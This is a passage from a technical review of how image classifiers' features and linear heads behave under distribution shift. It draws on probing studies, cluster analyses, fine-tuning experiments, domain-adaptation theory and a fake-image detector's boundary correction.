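The score is a reasonable measure of how far features move, but it doesn't measure whether they remain separable. If a group's spread stays the same, the score is the squared distance its mean moves, divided by twice the group's total variance. In the worked example with two Gaussian classes, the total variance is 2, so the score is 0.56 for the offset case (a move of 1.5), 1.0 for rotation (a move of 2) and 0.25 for overlap (a move of 1). Overlap has the lowest score, yet it is the only one of the three that a new head can't repair. If training squeezes a group's examples close together, the denominator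 is small, so even a modest movement of test examples gives a high score.

### Compression towards the output

*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) showed that a large image classifier divides into two parts. In a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a linear probe on layer 7 already reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. The remaining layers, called the tunnel, barely improved accuracy on the original classes. These layers pulled the examples of each class together, pushed the classes apart, and reduced the number of directions in which features vary substantially to about the number of classes.

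This compression hurts performance only a little on the training task but a lot on a different one. When Masarczyk and colleagues fitted probes to ten classes from another dataset, the probes usually performed best on the last layer before the tunnel. The tunnel was longer in deeper networks and shorter in networks trained on more classes. The number of training images made no clear difference to its length. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) attributes the tunnel to a form of neural collapse in intermediate layers.

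New classes are a harsher test than corrupted versions of the old ones, because the network isn't trained to keep them apart. Compressing features in the last layers could still make the classes of corrupted images harder to separate in a similar way. For example, fine texture might separate cats from dogs in clean photos, and outline might separate them less reliably. A network that uses the texture can drop the outline in its last layers without losing accuracy on clean photos. If noise then destroys the texture, a probe on the last layer has nothing left to use, but a probe on an earlier layer can still use the outline.

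In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on labelled data at every depth of a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet. They used 11 datasets, five of them corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. On flower photos, which resemble the pretraining data, accuracy was highest near the end of the network. On noisy images, it peaked earlier and then fell. After they fine-tuned the network on each dataset, probes on the last layer were the most accurate in every case.

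This contradicts an explanation from 2025, when Oscar Skean and co-workers attributed the advantage of intermediate layers to autoregressive pretraining. In this kind of pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of its input. Odonnat and colleagues point out that the earlier vision experiments used only ImageNet, which was part of the pretraining data, and so involved no shift. They rank the shift in their own datasets by how well the fine-tuned network does, but the network also does badly when corruption has destroyed part of the image. Their ranking therefore mixes distance from the pretraining data with difficulty.

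They also varied where they placed the probe within each layer. A transformer layer contains a feedforward network that expands the features to four times their size, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks them again. The table compares probes on the layer's output, the usual choice, with probes on the expanded features. Each score is from the layer where the probe did best.

| Images | Layer output | Expanded features |
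|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| Reduced contrast | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| Snow | 67.7% | 69.3% |
| Motion blur | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| Speckle noise | 59.8% | 63.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 58.2% | 61.9% |

The expanded features are better on every corruption but worse on clean images, so their greater number can't fully explain the gains. These gains are 1.6 to 3.7 points, while the fall from clean to corrupted images is 12 to 30 points at best. Most of the error in this experiment remains at every position that Odonnat and colleagues probed.

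### How class clusters break up

Probe accuracy doesn't describe the shape of the classes after corruption. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) studied that shape in a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They took the last layer's features for 200 test images, 20 per class, and linked any two images whose features were closer than a threshold. Each connected set of images is a cluster. Raising the threshold merges clusters until one is left. They compared the clusters at an intermediate threshold with the true classes.

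The analysis was repeated on corrupted images at three severities. Purity is the share of images that belong to the majority class of their cluster.

| Images | Network accuracy | Clusters | Purity | Share of a class in its largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.8% | 33 | 96% | 87% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 1 | 88.7% | 58 | 96% | 69% |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | 75.2% | 83 | 93% | 57% |
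| Gaussian noise, severity 5 | 68.3% | 128 | 95% | 37% |
| Fog, severity 1 | 95.2% | 30 | 93% | 88% |
| Fog, severity 3 | 92.2% | 34 | 92% | 83% |
| Fog, severity 5 | 75.8% | 94 | 92% | 53% |

Athreya and Rosen interpret this as each class breaking into small clusters that stay pure. The counts seem to fit a slightly different description, in which noise shrinks the core of each class and scatters the rest as isolated points. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the largest cluster of each class holds 37% of its 20 images, so these ten clusters hold about 74 images. The other 126 images form about 118 clusters, so nearly all of them are alone. On clean images, the same calculation gives about 26 images outside the main clusters.

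An isolated image is a pure cluster by definition, and Athreya and Rosen prove that purity reaches 100% when every image is its own cluster, whatever the features. With 128 clusters among 200 images, purity can't fall below 64%. A purity of 95% is therefore weak evidence that the classes haven't mixed, because purity doesn't measure whether an isolated cat image is closer to the other cats or to the dogs.

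At severity 5, the network classifies 68.3% of noisy images correctly, although only 37% lie in the main cluster of their class. At least 31% of all the images must therefore lie outside those clusters but still on the correct side of the original boundary. In these tests, accuracy falls as classes fragment, but a linear head can often still use the fragments.

A linear head needs each class to lie on its own side of a hyperplane, however scattered the class is there. A nearest-neighbour rule gives an input the label of the closest labelled example, so it needs an example of the correct class nearby. Suppose the positive class has five tight clusters at (3, −20), (3, −10), (3, 0), (3, 10) and (3, 20), and the negative class has five at the same heights with a first coordinate of −3. The vertical axis separates the classes perfectly.

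Suppose a researcher has labels for only two clusters of each class, the positive ones at heights −20 and 0 and the negative ones at heights 0 and 20. The widest-margin line between them is the vertical axis, so a linear probe classifies everything correctly. The nearest-neighbour rule misclassifies the positive cluster at height 20, because the closest labelled cluster is a negative one 6 units away. It also misclassifies the negative cluster at height −20, so its accuracy is 80%. When fragments alternate between classes, the nearest-neighbour rule does better than the linear probe, as it did with the clusters on the corners of a square.

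Results on real corrupted images are mixed. *Technical note on: Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry* (2026) compares a ResNet-50's own head with AdaNPC, a classifier that uses nearest neighbours and no target labels. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, AdaNPC scored 54.3% and the head 42.2% at severity 2, and 41.6% and 31.2% at severity 3. On motion blur, AdaNPC scored 1.3 points lower than the head at both severities. For noise, the features evidently contain more class information than the head uses, even though the clusters are already less distinct.

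### Corrupted images as their own neighbours

Athreya and Rosen studied corrupted images alone. When clean and corrupted images are mixed, the corruption can dominate the distances between them. Wang (2026), in *Robust Generalized Category Discovery*, added severe Gaussian noise to a quarter of a pool of unlabelled CIFAR-100 images. Among images from 20 classes for which the model had no labels, the nearest neighbour of every corrupted image in the features of a frozen DINO encoder was another corrupted image. If corruption had no effect on the features, the nearest neighbour would be corrupted about 25% of the time.

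The result comes from a single run with one corruption at the highest severity, so the exact figure of 100% may not hold elsewhere. Wang also doesn't report whether the neighbour belongs to the same class, so we can't tell whether the classes are still separable. Noise could produce the same figure by moving every class by the same large amount, which would leave the classes as separable as before, or by gathering all the noisy images into one region where the classes overlap.

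Another of Wang's experiments makes complete overlap unlikely. He trained the last block of the encoder and a classifier on 80 labelled classes, using clean labelled images and the mixed unlabelled pool. Accuracy on noisy images of those classes was 2.6%. Adding noisy copies of the labelled images raised it to 61.0% when the copies kept their labels, but only to 28.7% when they didn't. The noisy images therefore contain enough information to recognize most of the classes, but the classifier trained with only clean labels couldn't use it. Training changed the last block as well as the classifier, so the 58-point gain doesn't measure how much of the error could be recovered from frozen features.

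After this kind of training, noisy images from the unlabelled classes remained separate from the clean ones. Without noisy copies, only 8% of corrupted images had a clean image of their own class as their nearest clean neighbour, compared with 5% for guessing among 20 classes. A nearest-neighbour rule with clean reference images would be nearly useless in that feature space, but a linear head fitted to noisy labels might still work.

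### Recoverable and remaining error as severity rises

Studies that fit target probes to corrupted images seem to use a single severity for each corruption, so none directly measures how the two parts of the error change as corruption gets worse. A rough split is possible at the highest severity. With source labels, Uselis and Oh's vision transformer averaged 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10C at its best earlier layer. The best earlier layer beat the penultimate layer by 2 to 5 points in every network, so a source probe on the transformer's penultimate features should score 66% to 69%. The target probe on the same features scored 74.7%.

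Replacing the source probe with a target probe removes about 6 to 9 points of a total error of 31 to 34 points, or roughly a fifth to a quarter. About 25 points of error remain, and using the best earlier layer removes 1.3 of them. These figures are averages over many corruptions, and the baseline is a source probe, not the network's own head. A target probe could remove a much larger share of the error for corruptions that act more like an offset.

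At lower severities, only bounds are available. Before any refitting, the total error in Athreya and Rosen's network under Gaussian noise is 11.3% at severity 1, 24.8% at severity 3 and 31.7% at severity 5, up from 4.2% on clean images. Under fog, the error at the same severities is 4.8%, 7.8% and 24.2%. In the ResNet-50 comparison under Gaussian noise, AdaNPC removes 12.1 points of a 57.8-point error at severity 2 (21%) and 10.4 points of a 68.8-point error at severity 3 (15%). Some new classifier on those features can therefore recover at least this much, though not necessarily a linear one.

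Some of the remaining error at the highest severity would persist with any classifier. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit image features, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object. Results from that severity alone, including all of Uselis and Oh's corruption results, probably make the features look worse than results from milder corruption would.

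An experiment in *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) locates the damage inside the penultimate features. It uses pairs of clean and corrupted ImageNet images and a vision transformer whose accuracy falls by 42.1 points on the corrupted ones. The features divide into principal directions, which have the most influence on the head's scores, and directions with little or no influence. Replacing the corrupted values in the principal directions with those of the clean image recovered 40.9 points, or 97% of the loss. Replacing the values in the other directions recovered 15.9 points. (The two effects overlap, so they add up to more than the total.)

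This replacement requires the clean image, so it measures neither recoverable nor remaining error. But in a companion analysis with a ResNet-50, directions with no influence on the head contained linearly decodable information about how far the principal directions had moved. A new head could use that information to subtract the movement, just as a linear head can subtract a spurious feature from a mixed one. Training did not push the source head to learn this correction because its training images were clean.

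### Which layers to retrain

If corruption does its damage early in the network, changing the early layers should repair more than changing the head. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tested this by training one block of a network on a small labelled target set while keeping the rest frozen. The best block depended on the kind of shift:

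| Shift | Example | Best part to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted input | CIFAR-10 with noise or blur | First block |
| New subtypes of the same class | Different vegetables in the class "vegetable" | Middle block |
| Changed link between features and labels | CelebA, Waterbirds, swapped labels | Last layer |

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, training only the first block beat training the whole network by almost 3 points on average. The advantage appeared with as few as one labelled image per class and shrank as the number of labels grew. The results for CelebA and Waterbirds are consistent with the success of last-layer retraining on those datasets.

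A small network that computes v·φ(Bx), where x is the image, B the first layer's weights, φ a nonlinear function and v the head, shows why it matters which layer is changed. Suppose the corruption multiplies every image by an invertible matrix A. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the corruption exactly, so the original head is correct again. Changing only the head can't always fix the problem. If A swaps two pixels and the first layer uses only the first of them, the head never receives the information it needs. If instead the labels change and the images don't, the first layer is already right and the head has to change. Lee and colleagues prove versions of both results for two-layer networks.

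These findings are compatible with the higher probe accuracy at intermediate layers. A probe shows where the class is easiest to decode after the corruption has passed through the preceding layers. Retraining the first block changes the input to the later layers, so they can process a noisy image much as they would a clean one. The class may then become decodable at the end of the network.

Two datasets of real-world shifts allow a rough comparison between the head and the rest of the network. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from hospitals with different lighting and processing, and FMoW has satellite photos from different regions and years. Lee and colleagues started from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, and trained it on each source dataset.

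| Part retrained on target labels | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |
| Last three layers | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| First three layers | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Input embedding | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| Whole network | 92.3% | 38.9% |

On Camelyon17, retraining the last layer removes 3.9 points of the 13.8-point error, while retraining the embedding, the step that turns image patches into vectors, removes 9.4. On FMoW, retraining the last layer gains 1.4 points, with a standard deviation of 5.5 across runs, and retraining the last three layers gains 9.4. The last-layer figures come from small target sets, so they may understate what a well-fitted target probe could do. Without labels, adapting only the last layer had even less effect, leaving accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images at 67.8%, while adapting only the first layer raised it to 75.4%.

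## What theory says about misplaced heads and separable features

If a better head often exists on features the network already has, something in training must produce a worse one. One cause is a core feature that doesn't fully determine the class, as in the two-coordinate Waterbirds example. But heads also use the background even when the core feature separates the classes perfectly, which is harder to explain.

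### How training misplaces a head

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied linear classifiers on tasks that should be easy. A core feature determines the class in every domain, while a spurious feature takes the value +1 or −1 and matches the class in a share p of the training examples. The two features occupy separate coordinates and are independent within each class. Training still gives the spurious feature weight, through two mechanisms.

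Geometric skew arises because a large group tends to contain harder examples than a small one. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted maximum-margin classifiers to features of handwritten digits and found that the classifiers needed larger weights as the training set grew, so the gap between the classes shrank. They suspect that larger samples include more rare, difficult cases. A boundary that uses only the core feature therefore passes close to the majority group but far from the minority group, and tilting it towards the spurious feature increases its distance from the closest examples.

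For example, let x be the core coordinate and s the spurious one. In the positive class, the many examples with s = +1 have x as low as 0.5, while the few with s = −1 have x of at least 2.5. The negative class is the mirror image. The line x = 0, which ignores s, separates the classes with a margin of 0.5. The maximum-margin classifier is instead the line x + s = 0, with a margin of 1.06. Once the correlation breaks, this classifier misclassifies every positive example with s = −1 and x below 1. The line x = 0 still classifies these examples correctly, so all of the error is recoverable.

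Nagarajan and colleagues proved bounds on the spurious weight w for any task of this kind. Let r be the length of the smallest core-only weight vector that gives the minority group a margin of 1, divided by the length of the one that does the same for all the data. Then

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

In the example r is 0.4/2 = 0.2, so w must lie between 0.11 and 4, and it is in fact 0.67.

Statistical skew affects classifiers that stop training after a finite time. Suppose the data consist of only four points, with x = ±1 and s = ±1. The groups are now equally far from the line x = 0, and the maximum-margin classifier ignores s however strong the correlation is. Gradient descent takes a very long time to reach that classifier. With the exponential loss, continuous training from zero weights for a time t gives

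core weight = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

spurious weight = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

For p = 0.95, the spurious weight quickly rises to about 1.47 and stays there, while the core weight keeps growing logarithmically. The ratio of spurious to core weight therefore falls slowly, from 0.37 at t = 100 to 0.18 at t = 10,000 and 0.11 at t = 1,000,000. At t = 100, the head misclassifies any point whose spurious value favours the wrong class and is more than 2.7 times as large as in training.

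Early in training, all points have about the same loss, so each update moves the weights towards the average pattern in the data, which includes the spurious feature. By the time the classifier fits most points, the gradients are too small to correct this quickly. To test the mechanism in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues duplicated the majority examples in a dataset with no spurious correlation until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copying points doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the duplicated data depended more on the spurious feature, both on digits and on CIFAR-10.

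Balancing the groups removes both skews. When the minority group is as large and as varied as the majority, r approaches 1 and the upper bound on w approaches 0. When p = 0.5, the spurious weight in the four-point example is 0. This fits the finding of Hill and colleagues that a new head helps when its data are better balanced than the training set. Since their retrained heads also stayed far from the maximum-margin solution, statistical skew may be the more important of the two in practice. The theorems don't cover an encoder that mixes the core and spurious features or fails to learn the core one.

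### What a single head can do in two domains

The skews explain errors on groups that are rare in the training data. For a domain that is missing from it, the standard result is a bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every head h in a given family,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

where ε_S and ε_T are the source and target errors. The divergence d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of heads, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The last term, λ, is the joint error of the best single head. (With finite samples, the bound has an extra term for sampling error.)

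The proof compares h with the best joint head, h*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target inputs on which the two disagree. By the definition of d, this share is at most ½d larger than the share of source inputs on which they disagree. They can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, so the source share is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

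Unlabelled data are enough to estimate d, but not λ. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when λ is large, no head does well in both domains, so training on the source is unlikely to produce a good target head.

An accurate target probe doesn't make λ small, because the probe has to work in only one domain. In the offset case of the worked example, the best line for either domain has an error of 2.28%, but λ is 10.9%. The extreme case, like the 180-degree rotation, is a target with the same inputs as the source and the opposite labels. Each input is then an error for any given head in exactly one of the two domains, so

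ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1 for every head h

Reversing the sign of an accurate source head removes almost all of its target error. The divergence is 0 because the source and target inputs are identical, but λ is 1, so the bound is uninformative.

An encoder can create this situation from a harmless one. In a counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and target inputs between 1 and 2. The positive class is everything between −½ and 1½, so one rule classifies both domains perfectly. An encoder that adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs maps both domains onto the interval from 0 to 1. The positive class is now the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Each domain is still strictly separable, but λ has risen from 0 to 1.

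A method without target labels can't detect whether those labels are reversed relative to the source, because it receives the same information either way. It therefore returns the same head in both cases. That head's target errors in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one case it does no better than guessing.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves a more general result about three assumptions: the two input distributions are similar, some classifier does well in both domains, and the same input has the same label probabilities in both. If either of the first two is dropped, the remaining assumptions don't guarantee success for any method that lacks target labels. Giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target, a common remedy, can help greatly in one task and do great harm in another that is indistinguishable without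 target labels.

Whether target labels are necessary depends on how many plausible rules fit the available data. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, assume that a learner chooses among several feature maps, at least one of which keeps the source classes apart and places target inputs near source inputs of the same class. Source data alone are enough if every map that keeps the source classes apart also matches target inputs to the right classes. With unlabelled target data, only the maps that also place target inputs near source inputs have to meet this condition.

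Suppose the source has positive points at (1, 1) and negative points at (−1, −1), and the target has points at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Projecting onto either axis separates the source classes perfectly and maps every target point onto the projection of a source point, but the two projections give the target opposite labels. One labelled target point is enough to choose between them. Training a target probe takes far more labels because it searches over all possible directions.

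### When unlabelled data can locate the boundary

Theories of self-training describe conditions under which unlabelled data are enough. In self-training, a source head labels the target inputs, and a new classifier learns from these labels, called pseudolabels. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, count two inputs as neighbours if small changes, such as slight noise or cropping, can turn both into the same input. They make two assumptions about the neighbours:

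- **Expansion:** within a class, any set of inputs with a small enough probability P has a neighbourhood with a probability of at least cP, where c is greater than 1. No part of a class is then isolated from the rest.
- **Separation:** only a small share μ of inputs are so close to another class that a small change would alter their true class. The regions between classes are therefore sparse.

Suppose the source head mislabels a set of target inputs with total probability P. By expansion, the correctly labelled neighbours of these inputs have total probability at least (c − 1)P. A classifier that treats neighbours alike has to give both sets the same label. If c is large enough, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones, so the classifier fits the source head's labels better by changing the wrong ones.

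Wei and colleagues proved that the classifier with the best balance of fit and consistency has an error of at most

2/(c − 1) × (source head's target error) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

The theorem requires the source head to be wrong on less than a third of every target class. It also requires the expansion factor to be above 3 for sets up to the size of the largest share that the head gets wrong in any class. In the formula, c can't exceed 1 divided by that share. If the source head is wrong on 10% of each class and expansion is strong enough, the bound is 2.2% + 2.2μ. If it is wrong on 30%, the bound is 25.7% + 2.9μ, which is hardly an improvement. In the rotation example, a turn of more than about 78 degrees would break the one-third condition.

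A related theorem covers learning without labels. It assumes that expansion holds with c above 1 for sets of up to half a class, and that every class is large compared with μ. Under these conditions, a consistent classifier that predicts every class often enough recovers the true classes up to a permutation of their names. The names must come from the source head, which gives the wrong ones in the flipped-label case.

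Expansion is a weaker requirement than visibly tight clusters. Wei and colleagues show that it holds for Gaussian classes whose members are much further from each other than the class averages are from each other. It is also defined over all possible inputs, and neighbours are rare in a finite sample. They found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images by searching everything the image generator BigGAN can produce. The closest images in a sample of 100,000 were much further away. A nearest-neighbour test on a few thousand features can therefore miss connections that a trained classifier could use.

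The source head can even be wrong on the entire target if the two domains connect. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, divide the data into subgroups, such as poodles in the source and Labradors in the target, and assume expansion across each source subgroup and its target counterpart together. Labels can then spread from one to the other. The source head must choose the correct class more often than any other class in each source subgroup, by a margin m. If q is the largest ratio between a subgroup's share of the target and its share of the source, and c is at least 2, the target error is at most

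24 q μ / m

With two classes, a source head that is right on 90% of every source subgroup has m = 0.8. If q = 1, the bound is 30μ, so an overlap of 0.1% guarantees an error below 3%, but an overlap of 1% guarantees only an error below 30%. Cai and colleagues note that the argument also works with distances in a feature space. However, the domains may not be connected there. The nearest neighbours of Wang's severely noisy images were all noisy too, so there is no sign of a path from clean images to noisy ones.

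### When a source-trained head carries over

Self-training moves the boundary after the shift, while the theory of contrastive learning explains how an encoder can arrange its features so that a source-trained head already fits the target. In contrastive learning, an encoder learns without labels to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image, called a positive pair. *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) defines linear transferability as the property that a linear head trained on source labels is accurate on the target. This is stronger than separability. For example, photo dogs, photo cats, sketch dogs and sketch cats can form four linearly separable clusters even if the line between the photo classes misclassifies the sketches.

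Their proof treats images as points in a network, with stronger connections between images that are more likely to form a positive pair. It assumes that:

- the encoder minimizes the contrastive loss on unlabelled data from both domains, and has at least twice as many features as there are clusters
- at most a small share α of any image's connections leave its cluster, and no cluster falls into weakly connected parts
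- every target image has at least a share ρ of its connections to the source cluster of its own class, where ρ is at least 8α² and at least 8 times its share to any other source class.

If α is 1%, the last condition can hold when a sketch dog has 0.08% of its connections to photo dogs and at most 0.01% to photo cats. It may have far more connections to sketch cats than to photo dogs. The bound on target error falls exponentially as ρ/α² grows, so ρ must be well above this minimum for the guarantee to be useful.

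The reason is easiest to see with an unlimited number of features. The inner product of two images' features then equals the strength of their connection, up to scaling. A head that subtracts the average photo-cat feature vector from the average photo-dog one gives each sketch a score proportional to

(its connections to photo dogs) − (its connections to photo cats)

so it classifies the sketch by whichever source class it connects to more. With fewer features, this approximation becomes noisy. HaoChen and colleagues reduce the noise by multiplying the class averages by a power of the feature covariance matrix, which favours directions with high variance. Too high a power erases the link between matching classes.

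They tested these heads on two BREEDS datasets, built from ImageNet so that source and target contain different subtypes of the same classes. Every head used the same frozen features and only source labels.

| Head | Living-17, target accuracy | Entity-30, target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 54.7% | 46.4% |
| Class averages | 67.4% | 62.3% |
| Class averages times covariance | 72.0% | 65.1% |

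The best head removed 17.3 of the logistic regression's 45.3 points of target error on Living-17 and 18.7 of its 53.6 points on Entity-30, so at least 38% and 35% of that error was recoverable. Plain class averages did worse than logistic regression on the source, so choosing by source accuracy would have favoured the wrong head.

The gain from favouring high-variance directions seems to conflict with the results of Holstege and colleagues, who found that whitening, which removes that preference, helped on Waterbirds. The results probably differ because the directions encode different things. In these contrastive features they reflect groups of related images that span both domains, while on Waterbirds they include the background.

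### How much error a better head could remove

These theories specify when a good head exists or when a method can find it, but not how much error it would remove. A simple Gaussian model allows that calculation. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested thousands of models and found that, for many shifts, source accuracy predicts target accuracy almost exactly once both are on a scale based on the normal distribution. To explain this, they model two equally common classes with means μ and −μ and a standard deviation of σ in every direction. In the target, these change to

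μ′ = aμ + bΔ and σ′ = gσ

where a, b and g are positive constants and Δ is a random direction of length 1. A source head has no information about Δ, and in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The bΔ term therefore hardly affects the source head's accuracy, which depends only on a/g and its accuracy on the source.

A target probe can use the bΔ term. The best source head points along μ and has a target error of about Φ(−a‖μ‖/gσ). The best target head points along μ′ and has an error of Φ(−‖μ′‖/gσ), where ‖μ′‖ is about √(a²‖μ‖² + b²). In their simulation, Miller and colleagues set ‖μ‖ = 1, a = 0.7, b = 0.5 and g = 1, with σ so small that the ideal source head makes almost no errors. With σ = 0.5 instead, its source error is 2.28%, and the model gives these results:

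| b | g | Best source head's target error | Best target head's error | Recoverable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8.1% | 4.3% | 47% |
| 1 | 1 | 8.1% | 0.7% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 17.5% | 12.6% | 28% |

The first three rows have the same source and target errors, but the recoverable share ranges from none to nearly all. A precise trend between source and target accuracy therefore does not indicate whether the classes have mixed.

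In the rows where b is above 0, the better head could be found from enough unlabelled target data. The target features vary most along μ′, and the source head is accurate enough to identify which class lies on each side. This depends on the shift being random. If Δ pointed opposite to μ and b were 1, μ′ would be −0.3μ. The source head would then have an error of 72.6%, against 27.4% for the best head, and using it to label the sides would assign them to the wrong classes.

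The model also shows how ordinary noise can misplace a head. For many CIFAR-10 corruptions, including fog, the trend between source and target accuracy is tight, but for Gaussian noise it is weak, with an R² of 0.44. Miller and colleagues attribute the weak trend to the noise changing the shape of the data's covariance, and R² rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images. In a simulation of the effect, 490 of 500 features have a variance of 0.5 and the other ten have a variance of 0.005, and noise adds 0.125 to every feature's variance.

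The best source head relies heavily on the ten precise features, which the noise damages most. If the class means differ equally in every feature, the noise raises this head's error from 0.7% to 28.2%, while the best head for the noisy data has an error of 9.5%. Switching to that head would remove two thirds of the target error, even though the noise does not move the class means. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10C, the comparable share was a fifth to a quarter, averaged over all corruptions at the highest severity.

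## Whether the errors lie near a misplaced boundary

Descriptions of this problem often claim both that a better boundary exists and that the errors lie close to the current one. A target probe tests only the first claim. The second matters in practice because many methods treat predictions near the boundary as doubtful and those far from it as correct.

### What the source head's scores leave open

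In the worked example with two Gaussian classes, the source head uses only the first coordinate. After the 60-degree rotation, that coordinate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class. It has the same distribution in the overlap case, so anything computed from the head's scores does too, including confidence, entropy and distance from the boundary. In both cases, misclassified points lie 0.53 from the boundary on average, and correctly classified points lie 1.29 from it. However, a new head removes most of the error after rotation but none of it after overlap.

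Comparing the labels only with the scores doesn't help either. The AUC, also called AUROC, depends only on how the head ranks positive examples against negative ones, so changing the bias doesn't affect it.

| Case | Mean distance of errors from the source boundary | Source head's AUC | Best line's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 0.37 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Offset | 0.64 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Rotation | 0.53 | 92.1% | 99.8% |
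| Overlap | 0.53 | 92.1% | 92.1% |

The offset case is the easiest to repair, but its errors lie furthest from the boundary. About 22% of them have a confidence above 98%, compared with 14% of the errors after rotation or overlap. The distance of errors from the boundary therefore doesn't indicate whether a new head would help.

The two AUC columns distinguish the cases. If the source head's AUC has not fallen, a new bias is enough. If it has, the boundary has to rotate, and only a probe fitted to the full feature vectors shows whether rotating it would work. Some methods adjust the scale of the scores as well as the bias. With two classes, a positive scale changes the confidence of predictions but never the predicted class, so it can't improve accuracy beyond what a new bias achieves.

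### Fake-image detectors on unseen forgeries

Xie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Boundaries Matter*, measured both AUCs on a fake-image detector. Its encoder is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on 26 types of forgery, and its head is a single linear layer on 768 features. They tested the detector on 72 other types, grouped into 14 domains: four of face manipulation, six of fully generated images, two of edited photos and two of forged documents. In each domain they fitted a logistic regression to the frozen features of 80% of the images and tested it on the rest, choosing the penalty by cross-validation within the 80%.

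Averaged over the domains, the target probe reached 93.76% accuracy and the source head 80.03%, so the probe removed 69% of the source head's error (13.73 of 19.97 points). The probe's AUC was 98.02% and the source head's was 87.84%. Since the study computes AUC within each domain before averaging, setting a separate threshold for each domain could not close this gap. The boundary has to change direction as well as shift, which is consistent with the low cosines between heads that Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted to different domains.

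The cosine rule tested in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* gives a rough estimate of the angle between the source direction and the probe. Under a Gaussian model, the two AUCs correspond to class separations of 1.65 and 2.91 standard deviations. The source direction therefore keeps 0.57 of the probe's separation, which is the cosine of about 55 degrees. The same model predicts accuracies of 79.5% for the source direction with its best threshold and 92.7% for the probe, close to the measured values. These figures are averages over 14 domains, which differ widely.

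The features also group images by label. On average, 90.82% of a test image's five nearest neighbours share its label. This could partly reflect near-duplicates. Xie and colleagues split one of their additional datasets by video, so that frames from the same video wouldn't appear in both subsets, but they split the 14 domains at random. If those domains contain related images, the random split would raise the probe's accuracy too. But a few near-copies per image can't explain the neighbour result, because the share of neighbours with the same label falls only from 92.10% with one neighbour to 89.51% with twenty. They don't report a probe on CLIP's features from before the forensic training, so it is unclear how much of the probe's 93.76% accuracy depends on that training.

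They then tried to correct the boundary without labels, using a method called GraRA:

1. Take the 10% of target images with the lowest scores and the 10% with the highest as provisional real and fake examples. Shift all scores so that zero lies halfway between the median scores of these two groups.
2. Find 32 directions in which the target features vary most, giving more weight to images near the shifted boundary. Make all 32 perpendicular to the source head's weight vector.
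3. Link every image to its 240 most similar images and repeatedly average the predictions of linked images, which produces soft labels.
4. Fit 32 coefficients, one per direction, so that the new head matches the soft labels and gives linked images similar predictions. Add the result to the source head.

The ablations allow a comparison of several repairs on the same features.

| Head | Target labels | Accuracy | AUC |
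|---|---|---|---|
| Source head | No | 80.03% | 87.84% |
| Source head with shifted scores | No | 82.19% | 87.84% |
| All 769 parameters refitted to the soft labels | No | 80.05% | 88.13% |
| GraRA | No | 84.36% | 91.34% |
| Target probe | Yes | 93.76% | 98.02% |

Shifting the scores makes the errors more even, reducing the average gap between accuracy on real and on fake images from 18.63 points to 3.55. The shift recovers only 2.16 of the 13.73 points, though a threshold chosen with labels might recover somewhat more. GraRA recovers 4.33 points, a little under a third. The refitted full head gains almost nothing even though it has the same form as the target probe, so it lacks correct labels, not flexibility.

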